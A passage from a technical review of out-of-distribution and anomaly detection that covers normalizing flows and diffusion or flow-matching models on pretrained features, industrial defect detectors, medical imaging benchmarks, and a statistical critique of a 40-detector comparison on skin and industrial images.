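Kirichenko and colleagues used EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, to turn each image in CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN into 1,792 features. They then trained a RealNVP with eight coupling layers on each dataset's features and used the other two datasets as OOD data. The AUROC was above 0.999 on five of the six pairs. On the sixth, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, it was 0.73, compared with 0.060 for RealNVP trained on pixels.

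The flow therefore no longer assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, but the two sets of likelihoods still overlapped considerably. Maximum softmax probability separated the two datasets better, with an AUROC of 0.90 in tests by Lee's group.

Models without coupling layers can also show inversion on pixels that disappears on features. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data step by step. The model gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs when trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, but a lower likelihood when trained on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

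Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density rankings depend on the choice of coordinates still applies despite these results, because features are also a choice of coordinates, one that happens to suit the task. By the argument about density ratios, a threshold on feature density is the best test if unfamiliar images are spread evenly over feature space. That assumption is more plausible than an even spread over pixel space, where nearly every point is an image of random noise, but whether it holds depends on the network and on the kind of OOD image.

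### Finding and locating defects on industrial products

In a factory, a detector should ideally also show where the defect is. It can do this using feature maps from the earlier layers of a convolutional network. A feature map is a grid in which each position has a list of features describing the part of the image around it. If the flow scores each position separately, the scores form a coarse map of the defect, which the detector enlarges to the size of the image.

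This approach developed through five flow-based detectors. DifferNet, from 2021, was the first to show that a flow on pretrained features can detect industrial defects well. CS-Flow, CFLOW-AD, FastFlow and U-Flow followed, with different inputs and ways of handling position. The table summarises the descriptions of these detectors by Abu Zaid and colleagues and in *PatchFlow* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

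| Detector | What the flow receives | How it locates a defect |
|---|---|---|
| DifferNet | Features from AlexNet, an early convolutional network | Detects defective images well, but locates defects less accurately |
| CS-Flow | EfficientNet features at several scales, which interact inside the flow | A fully convolutional flow preserves the image's layout |
| CFLOW-AD | Features of one position, plus a code for where it is | Models what is normal at each position |
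| FastFlow | A whole feature map | Two-dimensional convolutions preserve the map's layout |
| U-Flow | Feature maps at several scales, in a U-shaped arrangement | Combines local likelihoods with wider context |

The same patch can be normal in one place and defective in another. For example, a metal nut should have a hole at its centre but not near its edge. CFLOW-AD can learn this difference from the position code, while FastFlow and U-Flow use the surrounding features.

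CS-Flow reached an average image-level AUROC of 0.987 on MVTec AD, according to the comparison in *PatchFlow*. PatchCore, a detector without a flow, reached 0.991. It stores features of normal patches and compares new patches with them.

PatchFlow combines PatchCore's features with a flow. It takes features from three depths of an EfficientNet, with the image at three sizes, and merges each position's features with those of its neighbours. A fully connected layer, the adapter, then reduces the features at each position to 768 numbers and is meant to adjust the ImageNet features to industrial images. A flow of RealNVP coupling layers maps these numbers to a standard normal distribution at each position. The image's score is the highest value in the anomaly map.

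The image-level AUROC was 0.993 on MVTec AD and 0.965 on VisA, where PatchCore reached 0.951 and CFLOW-AD reached 0.915. The features contributed more than the depth of the flow. On MVTec AD, the AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.978 with one image size instead of three, and to 0.985 with five flow steps instead of one.

The adapter introduces a risk similar to hypersphere collapse. If the adapter and the flow are trained together, the adapter can shrink all features towards a point while the flow stretches them back. The flow's output stays the same, but its log-determinant grows without limit. The loss that Zhang and colleagues give has no term that penalises this.

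The researchers also tested PatchFlow on die-cast valve bodies from a car manufacturer. They trained it on 78 flawless parts and tested it on 34 more, along with 36 images of parts on which they had placed nails. PatchFlow detected 33 of the 36 and raised no false alarms, for an accuracy of 95.7%. But nails are foreign objects, so this test doesn't measure how well PatchFlow detects the blisters, peeling and pits that motivated the work. The test was also small. A detector that wrongly flags 8% of flawless parts would have about a 6% chance of raising no false alarm on 34 of them.

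### Replacing affine layers with a constant determinant

CFLOW-AD, FastFlow and U-Flow use affine coupling layers, so their log-determinant varies with the input. Abu Zaid and colleagues tested whether this variation helps. They replaced the affine layers with additive ones, which only shift the features, and added invertible linear layers with a fixed determinant to make up for the lost flexibility. The modified flows have a constant determinant, which makes them a form of Deep SVDD, as shown earlier.

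They ran both versions of each detector three times on every category of MVTec AD and VisA. They took architectures and settings from the original papers, did not tune them for particular categories, and kept the pretrained networks fixed. The table gives the average AUROC ± the standard deviation between runs, averaged over categories. "Image" refers to detecting defective images and "pixel" to locating the defect. "CFlow" is their name for CFLOW-AD.

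| Test | Determinant | FastFlow | U-Flow | CFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, image | Variable | 0.913 ± 0.015 | 0.927 ± 0.046 | 0.725 ± 0.128 |
| | Constant | 0.910 ± 0.009 | 0.945 ± 0.006 | 0.908 ± 0.011 |
| MVTec AD, pixel | Variable | 0.958 ± 0.004 | 0.959 ± 0.028 | 0.954 ± 0.010 |
| | Constant | 0.968 ± 0.002 | 0.970 ± 0.004 | 0.966 ± 0.000 |
| VisA, image | Variable | 0.880 ± 0.017 | 0.846 ± 0.067 | 0.825 ± 0.083 |
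| | Constant | 0.877 ± 0.006 | 0.856 ± 0.006 | 0.884 ± 0.009 |
| VisA, pixel | Variable | 0.963 ± 0.007 | 0.958 ± 0.038 | 0.978 ± 0.005 |
| | Constant | 0.988 ± 0.000 | 0.957 ± 0.018 | 0.982 ± 0.000 |

The constant determinant made results more repeatable in all twelve comparisons. It clearly raised the average for CFlow on images but changed it little for FastFlow. The largest improvement was on metal nuts, where the original CFlow had an AUROC of 0.326 ± 0.426, which is worse than chance on average and varied widely between runs. With a constant determinant, its AUROC was 0.993 ± 0.002.

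The original CFlow located defects well on MVTec AD, with a pixel-level AUROC of 0.954, but it often ranked whole images wrongly. A few extreme scores in flawless images may explain the difference. They can spoil the image-level ranking if an image's score depends on the highest values in its map, but they would hardly affect an AUROC calculated over millions of pixels.

The averages also hide losses in individual categories. FastFlow's AUROC fell in 11 of the 15 MVTec AD categories, including from 0.918 to 0.710 on cables, but large gains on hazelnuts, screws and toothbrushes kept its average steady. CFlow's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.721 on grids. These results varied little between runs, so the losses are probably not due to chance.

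A further test on MVTec AD replaced the affine layers without adding the linear layers. This raised the image-level AUROC by 0.18 for CFlow and 0.02 for U-Flow, about as much as both changes together. For FastFlow, it lowered the AUROC by 0.07, and the linear layers were needed to reverse this drop. The researchers could not test the linear layers with affine coupling because training the combination was unstable. They traced similar failures in other experiments to determinants that exploded in parts of the input space.

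The experiment is good evidence that a constant determinant makes an untuned detector more reliable. A variable determinant can still give good results, since PatchFlow uses RealNVP layers and reaches 0.993 on MVTec AD. Tuning may avoid the instability, but defect detectors train without defective images, so a factory may not notice a bad run until it has found some defects by other means. The variation also makes published comparisons less certain, because with a standard deviation of 0.128, two single runs of the same detector on one category can easily differ by 0.1.

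### Brain scans and small medical images

A flow on features can also detect out-of-distribution inputs to an existing medical classifier. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani et al., 2025) does this without changing the classifier, which matters in hospitals because changing an approved model may require a new approval. The method averages the features from each of the classifier's five stages over all positions, joins the averages into one vector and scales it to a fixed length. A flow with four RealNVP coupling layers then learns the density of these vectors.

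To test the method, they assembled a benchmark called MedOOD from public collections. The ID data are T1-weighted MRI scans (a standard type) of adults with glioma, a brain tumour. The classifier has to distinguish glioblastomas from lower-grade tumours. They trained both the classifier and the flow on 274 scans from several centres. The 155 ID test scans include 80 from a hospital in Bern that contributed no training data, so a good detector has to accept scans from a new hospital as ID.

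The OOD data consist of 21 sets in five groups. One group contains simulated faults, which the researchers made by altering 75 ID test scans in ten ways. The other groups contain real scans. Each AUROC value is an average over the sets in one group.

| Kind of shift | OOD scans | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image faults | Ten simulated faults, such as head motion, noise and low resolution | 0.910 |
| Population | Children; patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 0.703 |
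| Imaging method | Two other types of MRI; CT | 0.944 |
| Diagnosis | Multiple sclerosis, stroke, earlier epilepsy surgery, healthy brains | 0.684 |
| Organ | Abdomen, lower spine | 1.000 |

Across all OOD scans, the flow had an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.809 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.807 for ViM, which combines a measure of how unusual the features are with the classifier's outputs. Both differences were statistically significant. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of only 0.466. The flow was still far from ready for routine use, because a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD scans would also flag 68% of the ID scans.

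The overall figure depends on the mix of scans. More than a third of the OOD scans contain simulated faults, and the flow detected five of the ten faults perfectly. Its performance was close to chance on stroke patients (0.590), patients in sub-Saharan Africa (0.601) and healthy adults (0.627). The result for healthy adults is plausible because the classifier only has to distinguish two grades of tumour, so it didn't need to learn whether a tumour is present.

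Feature depth also matters. Using all five stages gave the best overall result, but using only the last two worked better for changes in diagnosis or population. The early stages probably preserve the fine image detail that reveals noise and other faults, and this detail may obscure differences in anatomy.

Lotfi and colleagues also used MedMNIST, a collection of medical images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, with a classifier trained to recognise organs in horizontal CT slices of the abdomen. The flow's AUROC was 0.938, compared with 0.881 for ViM and 0.647 for the Mahalanobis score. But about two thirds of the OOD images were chest X-rays, skin photographs, microscope images and other types that the flow separated almost perfectly. On abdominal CT slices in the other two directions, its AUROC was 0.782 and 0.858.

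The flow trained only on ID images, but during training the researchers kept the version that best separated ID validation images from one OOD set (T2-weighted MRI for MedOOD and breast ultrasound for MedMNIST). Neither set appears in the test results, but T2-weighted scans are more like some of the MRI types in the test than like a new disease. A hospital repeating the procedure would need some OOD images of its own.

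### The choice of network matters more than the density model

If features are what makes likelihood work, changing the network should affect the result more than changing the density model. Ding and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs. Their density model is a score-based diffusion model, which defines a smooth path from a feature list z(0) to a point z(1) in a simple noise distribution. The log-likelihood is

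$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_1(z(1)) + \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot f_\theta(z(t),t)\,dt$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the point's velocity along the path. Its divergence, $\nabla\cdot f_\theta$, measures how fast the space around the point expands, and the integral replaces a flow's log-determinant. The layers need no special structure, but the method estimates the divergence from random samples, so the likelihood is approximate. Working with features also reduces computation. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the trained model can score 1,500 feature lists per second.

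The researchers compared it with two simpler scores that need no labels, the nearest-neighbour distance and the residual. The residual measures how much of a feature list lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. The features came from MAE, DINO and DINOv2, three networks trained on unlabelled images. The table gives the average AUROC over four OOD collections.

| Network | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
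|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |

Switching networks changed the AUROC of the diffusion likelihood by 0.29, while the three scores differed by at most 0.03 on any one network. Likelihood inversion can also occur in feature space. With MAE features, the diffusion model's AUROC was 0.414 on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, and the two simpler scores were also below 0.5. With DINOv2 features, all three were above 0.99 on the same photographs.

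Medical images gave a similar result. Ding and colleagues treated microscope images of healthy tissue as ID and images with tumours as OOD. The diffusion model had an AUROC of 0.894 with features from UNI, a network trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 with features from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score fell similarly, from 0.884 with UNI to 0.608 with DINO.

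With labels, the diffusion model can learn a separate density for each class. On features from a vision transformer trained as a classifier, this raised its AUROC from 0.952 to 0.964, the highest of all the methods tested. ViM reached 0.962. The Mahalanobis score, which uses a far less flexible density model with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance matrix, reached 0.960, only 0.004 lower than the diffusion model. ViM did better than the diffusion model on five other classifiers, by 0.08 on one convolutional network. Ding and colleagues suggest that the longer feature vectors of convolutional networks may need a more powerful density model.

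They trained diffusion models of different sizes and for different lengths of time on features from DINOv2, the only network on which they tested whether a better fit helps. The models with fewer bits per dimension on ID data also detected OOD images better. On pixels, a better fit does not guarantee better detection, as the experiments with artificial data sources showed. Good features therefore seem to restore the link between density and familiarity that a likelihood detector relies on, but the MAE results show that not all features do so.

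### Flow matching without a likelihood

Some recent detectors still learn a path between noise and normal features but no longer calculate a likelihood. They use flow matching, which trains a network to predict the direction and speed of movement from noise to data. Perrone Ribeiro, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *Flownomaly*, apply it to industrial inspection with only one, two or four flawless images per category. Their method takes patch features x from DINOv2 and mixes them with Gaussian noise ε:

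$$z_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the original patch. The velocity along this straight line is x − ε, and a small network v learns to predict it from the mixture z_t and the time t. Since x = z_t + (1 − t)(x − ε), a perfect prediction of the average velocity also gives the average normal patch that could have produced the mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z_t] = z_t + (1-t)\,v(z_t,t)$$

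Flownomaly scores a new patch by adding noise, calculating this estimate in a single step and taking the squared distance between the estimate and the original patch. Suppose normal patches had a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1. At t = 0.65, if the random noise were zero, a patch of value 1 would have an estimate of 0.78 and score 0.05. A patch of value 4 would have an estimate of 3.10 and score 0.81. Unusual patches score higher because their estimates are farther from the original values. Flownomaly is therefore a reconstruction model that works on features, and it needs neither a determinant nor an invertible network.

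When t is near 0, the estimate is close to the average normal patch whatever the input, and when t is near 1, it is close to the input itself. Flownomaly chooses t, typically 0.65, using only rotated copies of the normal images. It looks for a value at which small changes to a patch have a large effect on the score relative to the highest scores of normal patches.

With one normal image per category, Flownomaly reached an image-level AUROC of 0.978 on MVTec AD and 0.953 on VisA. The best competing methods reached 0.979 and 0.932. With four images, its AUROC on VisA was 0.963, nearly the same as PatchFlow's 0.965 with the full training set. But the two detectors use different pretrained networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of flow matching.

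Here too, the choice of features made a large difference. Taking them from shallower layers of DINOv2 lowered the AUROC on MVTec AD from 0.978 to 0.857, and using the smallest version of DINOv2 lowered it to 0.947. Following the path from noise to data in 20 steps instead of one changed the AUROC by at most 0.002.

Perrone Ribeiro and colleagues describe several other detectors based on flow matching. One still estimates a substitute for density, and others score how far the predicted movement departs from what is expected for normal data. Dropping the likelihood avoids the problems of the determinant but does not help when each patch's features look normal. In one cable image, two wires had swapped places, and on a circuit board, a missing component exposed background that also appears on normal boards. Flownomaly's anomaly map was essentially empty in both cases because the method scores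 each patch separately and has no model of how the parts should fit together.

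## Forty detectors compared on skin and industrial images

Few studies test flows, Deep SVDD and classifier-based detectors on the same images. In a CVPR 2026 paper, Anthony and colleagues did this for 40 detectors, including RealNVP and Deep SVDD. They found that most detectors flag an artefact more reliably when its colour is similar to that of the part of the image the classifier relies on. They call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting passes by a basketball team in white shirts often missed someone in a black gorilla suit.

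Red ink next to a reddish-brown lesion was easier for most of the 40 detectors to detect than black ink, even though red is closer to the lesion's colour. This contradicts the usual assumption that OOD inputs become harder to detect as they become more like the training data.

### Detectors and images

Thirty of the detectors work with a finished task classifier; 17 of these are feature-based and 13 are confidence-based. Five more require training the classifier differently, for example with an extra class for unfamiliar images. The last five are trained separately. Many detectors have settings, such as which hidden layer to read, and the researchers tried 3,795 settings in total. They trained every model 25 times, in five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, and used three classifier architectures. The results below are for ResNet18, a small convolutional network, unless stated otherwise.

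The main tests used skin photographs from ISIC. The detectors had to separate 6,316 clean test photographs from photographs showing ink or a colour chart, neither of which appeared in the classifier's training images. According to Anthony and colleagues, a ResNet18 diagnosed 90.8% of ID images correctly but only 74.3% of OOD images, so failing to detect an artefact can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

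To sort the artefacts by colour, the researchers measured how far each colour lies from the average lesion colour. On a scale from 0 to 255, lesions average 176 for red, 116 for green and 77 for blue. Orange charts average 207, 123 and 48, which gives a distance of

$$\sqrt{31^2 + 7^2 + 29^2} \approx 43$$

Colours closer than 90 count as similar. This includes red (81) and yellow (86) charts, but not white or grey (100), black (124), green (128) or blue (130) charts. Among the inks, red counts as similar, while green, purple and black do not.

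There are 947 similar and 1,186 dissimilar charts, after the researchers excluded those covering 10% or more of the image, which are easy to detect in any colour. The ink groups are much less balanced, with 22 photographs containing red ink and 2,342 containing ink of another colour.

### What the separately trained detectors received

Anthony and colleagues trained one RealNVP flow per class on the task classifier's hidden features h. They first whitened these features, using each class's mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c to make them uncorrelated with variance 1. Each flow had six affine coupling layers.

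Whitening makes this detector a close relative of the Mahalanobis score. If the flow left the whitened features unchanged, its log-likelihood would be

$$\log p = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c) + \text{constant}$$

This is half the Mahalanobis score for that class, plus a constant, except that each class has its own covariance matrix. The coupling layers can add only what they learn about the features beyond their means and covariances. The comparison therefore doesn't test a flow trained directly on skin photographs.

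Deep SVDD learned from the photographs alone, using a 32-output network with the usual autoencoder pretraining. Foreign patch interpolation, which also does not estimate a density, learns to recognise patches from a different image.

The two remaining detectors use a diffusion model. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Pinaya and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method, in which the model reconstructs an image from copies with different amounts of added noise, and the reconstruction errors determine the score. One version measures the error in pixel values and the other in the features of a pretrained network. The pixel version took about 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis score.

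### Results on skin photographs

The table gives the AUROC for the best setting of each detector. Deep SVDD and foreign patch interpolation share a row, which gives the lower and higher of their two values. The last column gives the drop in AUROC from similar to dissimilar colours, averaged over ink and charts, in points of 0.01.

| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts | Mean drop |
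|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 7.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| ViM | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| RealNVP on classifier features | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 10.1 |
| Deep SVDD and foreign patch interpolation | 0.62–0.78 | 0.39–0.54 | 0.77–0.88 | 0.74–0.85 | 13.1–13.9 |
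| Diffusion, pixel error | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 | −2.3 |
| Diffusion, feature error | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.86 | −0.6 |

RealNVP has the highest average of all 40 detectors over these four tests, at 0.85, just ahead of nearest neighbours at 0.84. Only two detectors beat it on red ink, but 17 of the 30 detectors that work with a finished classifier beat it on other ink, which accounts for almost all of the inked photographs. No detector scored above 0.75 on this other ink.

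Deep SVDD did much worse on ink of other colours, with an AUROC of at most 0.54, which is close to guessing. One of the two detectors in its row fell to 0.39, so it tended to rank photographs with dark ink as more familiar than clean ones. Neither of the two estimates a density, so reversed rankings also occur in detectors that don't use likelihoods.

The confidence-based detectors show the opposite pattern to RealNVP. Ink colour barely affects them, and they include most of the better detectors on dissimilar ink, but many are little better than chance on colour charts. A chart lies beside the lesion, so it may barely change the classifier's output even though the classifier's features still contain evidence of something unusual.

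### How large the colour effect is

Anthony and colleagues report a mean drop of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors, 1.5 for confidence-based detectors and 6.8 for separately trained ones. The last group has a standard deviation of 7.7 points because three of its detectors dropped by 10 to 14 points, while both diffusion detectors did slightly better on dissimilar colours. The paper gives a standard deviation of 1.8 for the feature-based group, but the 17 individual drops it lists range from 1.5 to 15.8 points and have a standard deviation of 3.9, so this group is less uniform than the paper suggests.

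The mean drops also combine two quite different results. Averaging the individual results separately for ink and charts gives:

| Group | Detectors | Drop on ink | Drop on charts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 17 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Confidence-based | 13 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Different classifier training | 5 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Separately trained | 5 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 6.8 |

Feature-based and confidence-based detectors dropped by the same amount on charts. The whole difference between the two groups comes from ink, where 22 photographs represent the similar colour.

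However, a drop of one or two points can matter more to a good detector than to a poor one. When the Mahalanobis score falls from 0.967 to 0.954 on charts, the share of wrongly ranked pairs rises from 3.3% to 4.6%, an increase of about 40%. When maximum softmax probability falls from 0.574 to 0.554, the share rises from 42.6% to 44.6%, an increase of only about 5%.

### Recoloured charts and darkened hearts

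Red and blue charts might differ in more than colour. For example, clinics that use one kind might place the chart closer to the lesion. To rule this out, the researchers changed only the charts' colours. They turned the red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion. This shifts the average of each colour channel but preserves the chart's texture.

When the researchers recoloured charts to match lesions, the AUROC rose by about four points for Deep SVDD and foreign patch interpolation, and by 0.7 points for the Mahalanobis score. When they turned the charts black, it fell by at least four points for the first two methods and by 2.9 for the Mahalanobis score. These results are good evidence that colour itself has an effect, though a modest one on charts. Nearest neighbours lost 1.7 points even when the charts matched the lesions' colour, so the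 recolouring may also have made the charts less conspicuous in some other way. The researchers did not recolour ink, where the effect appeared much larger.

Seven methods for finding the pixels that influence a classifier all highlighted the lesion. This does not show that the lesion's colour determines what a detector flags, because red might be easier to detect in any skin photograph, whichever pixels influence the classifier.

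The chest X-ray experiment tests this more directly. Its classifier looks for enlarged hearts, and the heart appears bright on an X-ray. The researchers pasted in squares of varying brightness and used the Mahalanobis score to detect them. The AUROC was 6.3 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the heart in every training image and trained new classifiers, the AUROC was instead 4.3 points lower for the brightest squares.

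This is the strongest evidence that the region the classifier uses matters, because only the heart's appearance changed and the squares stayed the same. But the experiment tested only the Mahalanobis score, so it does not show that the heart's brightness would affect Deep SVDD in the same way, since Deep SVDD is trained without diagnoses.

The effect also depends on how the classifier is trained. The main experiments did not use random colour changes during training, a common way to make classifiers more robust. With mild random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation, the effect reversed for maximum softmax probability, which had an AUROC of 0.64 on red ink and 0.72 on other ink. The Mahalanobis score improved on both, to 0.86 and 0.71, but the gap remained. Stronger changes lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by 5.5 percentage points.

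### The high-variance explanation

Anthony and colleagues explain the large drops of feature-based detectors by the directions in which features vary. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in feature space and the variance λ_k of the training images along each. For each direction k, they then measured how well an image's position along it separates similar from dissimilar artefacts:

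$$I_k = \max(\mathrm{AUC}_k,\; 1-\mathrm{AUC}_k)$$

A value of 0.5 means the direction carries no information about the colour group, and 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. In an early layer of ResNet18, I_k and log λ_k had a rank correlation of 0.47, so the directions that respond to an artefact's colour tend to be those along which clean photographs vary a lot.

The Mahalanobis score gives little weight to directions with high variance. If a direction has a variance of 25, ink that shifts an image by 5 units along it adds only 1 to the squared distance, which is no more than the average for clean images in that direction. A large change of colour can therefore have little effect on the score.

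To test this explanation, the researchers used colour charts to find the five directions with the highest I_k, removed them from the features, and tested the detectors on ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.76 on dissimilar ink and stayed at about 0.77 on red ink. Two other detectors, which use the size of the features or of the activations, improved by more than 20 points on dissimilar ink. But a fourth detector got worse on both kinds of ink, and removing ten directions instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 0.59 on dissimilar ink and 0.54 on red ink.

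The experiment shows that these directions matter, but it only partly fits the explanation. If the Mahalanobis score misses dark ink because it gives the colour directions too little weight, giving them no weight should not help. The improvement makes more sense if these directions mostly add variation among clean photographs, which hides the signs of ink elsewhere in the features. The remedy also requires labelled examples of artefacts in different colours, which an operator may not have.

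The explanation could apply to RealNVP as used here. Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, so it shrinks shifts along high-variance directions, as the Mahalanobis score does. RealNVP's 18-point drop on ink would therefore be expected. The explanation would not necessarily apply to a flow trained on pixels or on the features of an unrelated network, because such a flow never uses the classifier's feature space and nothing in its training singles out the lesion.

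The explanation, in this form, also cannot account for Deep SVDD and foreign patch interpolation, which do not use the classifier's features but still lost at least 23 points between red and other ink. Their own features might vary in a similar way, but the researchers analysed only the classifier's. A simpler possible explanation is that black and purple ink resembles the dark hairs and moles in clean photographs, which could make it hard for any model of skin images to detect. The diffusion detectors were also trained on clean photographs without diagnoses but showed no such drop on ink, so this resemblance, if it is the cause, does not affect every kind of score.

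### Pills, metal nuts and small test sets

The industrial tests used two categories of MVTec AD, with classifiers trained on 233 photographs of pills in five classes and 286 of metal nuts in four. Ink was the OOD artefact in both. The published results cover only the 30 detectors that work with a finished classifier, so there is no comparison with RealNVP or Deep SVDD on these images. Four of the 30 had the following AUROC values:

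| Detector | Pills, red ink (similar) | Pills, yellow ink | Nuts, similar ink | Nuts, dissimilar ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| ViM | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

For the nuts, it is unclear which ink counts as similar. The supplement's colour table lists blue ink as 40.9 units from the metal's average colour and black ink as 45.1, so the limit of 42 makes blue similar and black dissimilar, but the captions of the result tables have them the other way round. The colour table may have the two names swapped, because the colour it calls black contains more blue than the one it calls blue. Either way, the two inks' distances differ by only about four units, while the colour charts' distances from the lesion colour range from 43 to 130.

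The test sets are also very small, with 18 inked pills and 16 inked nuts. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, estimates how much an AUROC would vary between random samples of images. For an AUROC of A, with m OOD images and n ID images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}$$

with

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

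Q₁ estimates the probability that two random OOD images both score as more unfamiliar than one random ID image, and Q₂ the probability that one OOD image scores as more unfamiliar than two ID images. For an AUROC of 0.75 with 18 inked and 58 clean pills, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625, so

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1875 + 17 \times 0.0375 + 57 \times 0.0804}{18 \times 58}} \approx 0.072$$

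A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.61 to 0.89. The paper's own 95% intervals for pills are mostly ±0.01 or ±0.02 because they measure only how much the average over 25 training runs might vary. More runs would narrow those intervals but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about new pills, because every run includes the same 18 inked pills. With only those 18, the standard error would be 0.067 even if the number of clean pills were unlimited.

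Splitting the pills by colour makes the estimates even less precise. At the same AUROC, the standard error is 0.09 for the 12 pills with red ink and 0.12 for the six with yellow ink. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC differs by 0.07 between the two colours, which is less than either standard error.

The same distinction applies to the skin photographs. Anthony and colleagues report that RealNVP and the Mahalanobis score perform significantly worse on inked photographs (p < 0.00001). They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare pairs of results from the 25 training runs. It shows that the drops recur across retrained models tested on the same inked photographs, but not how they would vary with other photographs.

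RealNVP's AUROC is 0.84 on the 22 red-ink photographs and 0.66 on other ink, with standard errors of 0.053 and 0.007 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. The 18-point drop is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Mahalanobis score drops by 13 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence of a real difference. Both calculations assume that the photographs are independent, so they understate the uncertainty if several came from the same patient.

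The supplement also reports the area under the risk–coverage curve, but this does not solve the problem. The results suggest that this measure depends on the numbers of images, although Anthony and colleagues chose it as unaffected by them. NuSA, a feature-based detector, ranks red ink and other ink equally well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for both. However, its area under the risk–coverage curve is about 107 times as large for other ink (12.85) as for red ink (0.12), and there are about 106 times as many photographs with other ink.

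### The best setting for each test

For all these results, Anthony and colleagues used the OOD test images to choose the best setting separately for each kind of artefact. A hospital without examples of ink could not make this choice, and the best setting for red ink may be poor for black ink. The RealNVP values for red ink and for other ink may therefore come from different layers of the classifier, in which case no single detector achieved both.

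For the Mahalanobis score, the effect of ink colour depended on the layer. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink in most layers but not all, so a study that tested only one layer could have missed the effect.

Choosing the best of many settings also favours detectors with more settings to try. With ResNet18, the numbers were:

| Detector | Settings tried |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 330 |
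| Mahalanobis score | 66 |
| RealNVP | 66 |
| ViM | 12 |
| Foreign patch interpolation | 6 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 |
| Deep SVDD | 1 |
| Each diffusion detector | 1 |

Choosing the best of 66 settings could create a colour effect where none exists. If all the settings were equally good and their measured AUROCs differed only by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, roughly the standard error for 22 red-ink photographs, the best would appear about 0.12 better than it really is. With a standard deviation of 0.007, as for the 2,342 photographs with other ink, it would appear only about 0.02 better. The real effect of this selection must be smaller, because all settings use the same photographs and neighbouring layers have similar features, so their errors are far from independent. Selection also can't explain the drop for Deep SVDD, which had a single setting.

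The fairest comparison in the study is between RealNVP and the Mahalanobis score, since both had the same 66 layers to choose from. RealNVP was 7 points better on red ink, 2 points better on other ink and about 1 point worse on charts. The gain on red ink comes from the 22 photographs, so the study provides little evidence that a flow detects these artefacts better than a Gaussian fitted to the same features. The researchers tried only one network, output size and training procedure for Deep SVDD, so its low scores may partly reflect a poor configuration.

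## Why other benchmark tables disagree about the two families

In OpenOOD's 2022 results table, Deep SVDD performs well in one column and close to chance in the others. Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.908 on MVTec AD, where the task is to find defects in one kind of product at a time. With CIFAR-10 photographs as ID data, its AUROC is 0.564 on near-OOD images and 0.589 on far-OOD images. OpenMax, a classifier-based detector that adjusts the class probabilities to leave room for an unknown class, reaches 0.858 and 0.862 with the same ID data.

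The table below adds two more separately trained detectors and two more classifier-based ones. CutPaste trains a network to recognise patches cut from an image and pasted back elsewhere. DRÆM compares an image with its reconstruction. For "unseen digits", the ID data are six of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and the OOD data are the other four.

| Detector | MVTec AD | Unseen digits | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD |
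|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.908 | 0.558 | 0.564 | 0.589 |
| CutPaste | 0.912 | 0.465 | 0.803 | 0.832 |
| DRÆM | 0.970 | 0.577 | 0.773 | 0.833 |
| OpenMax | – | 0.973 | 0.858 | 0.862 |
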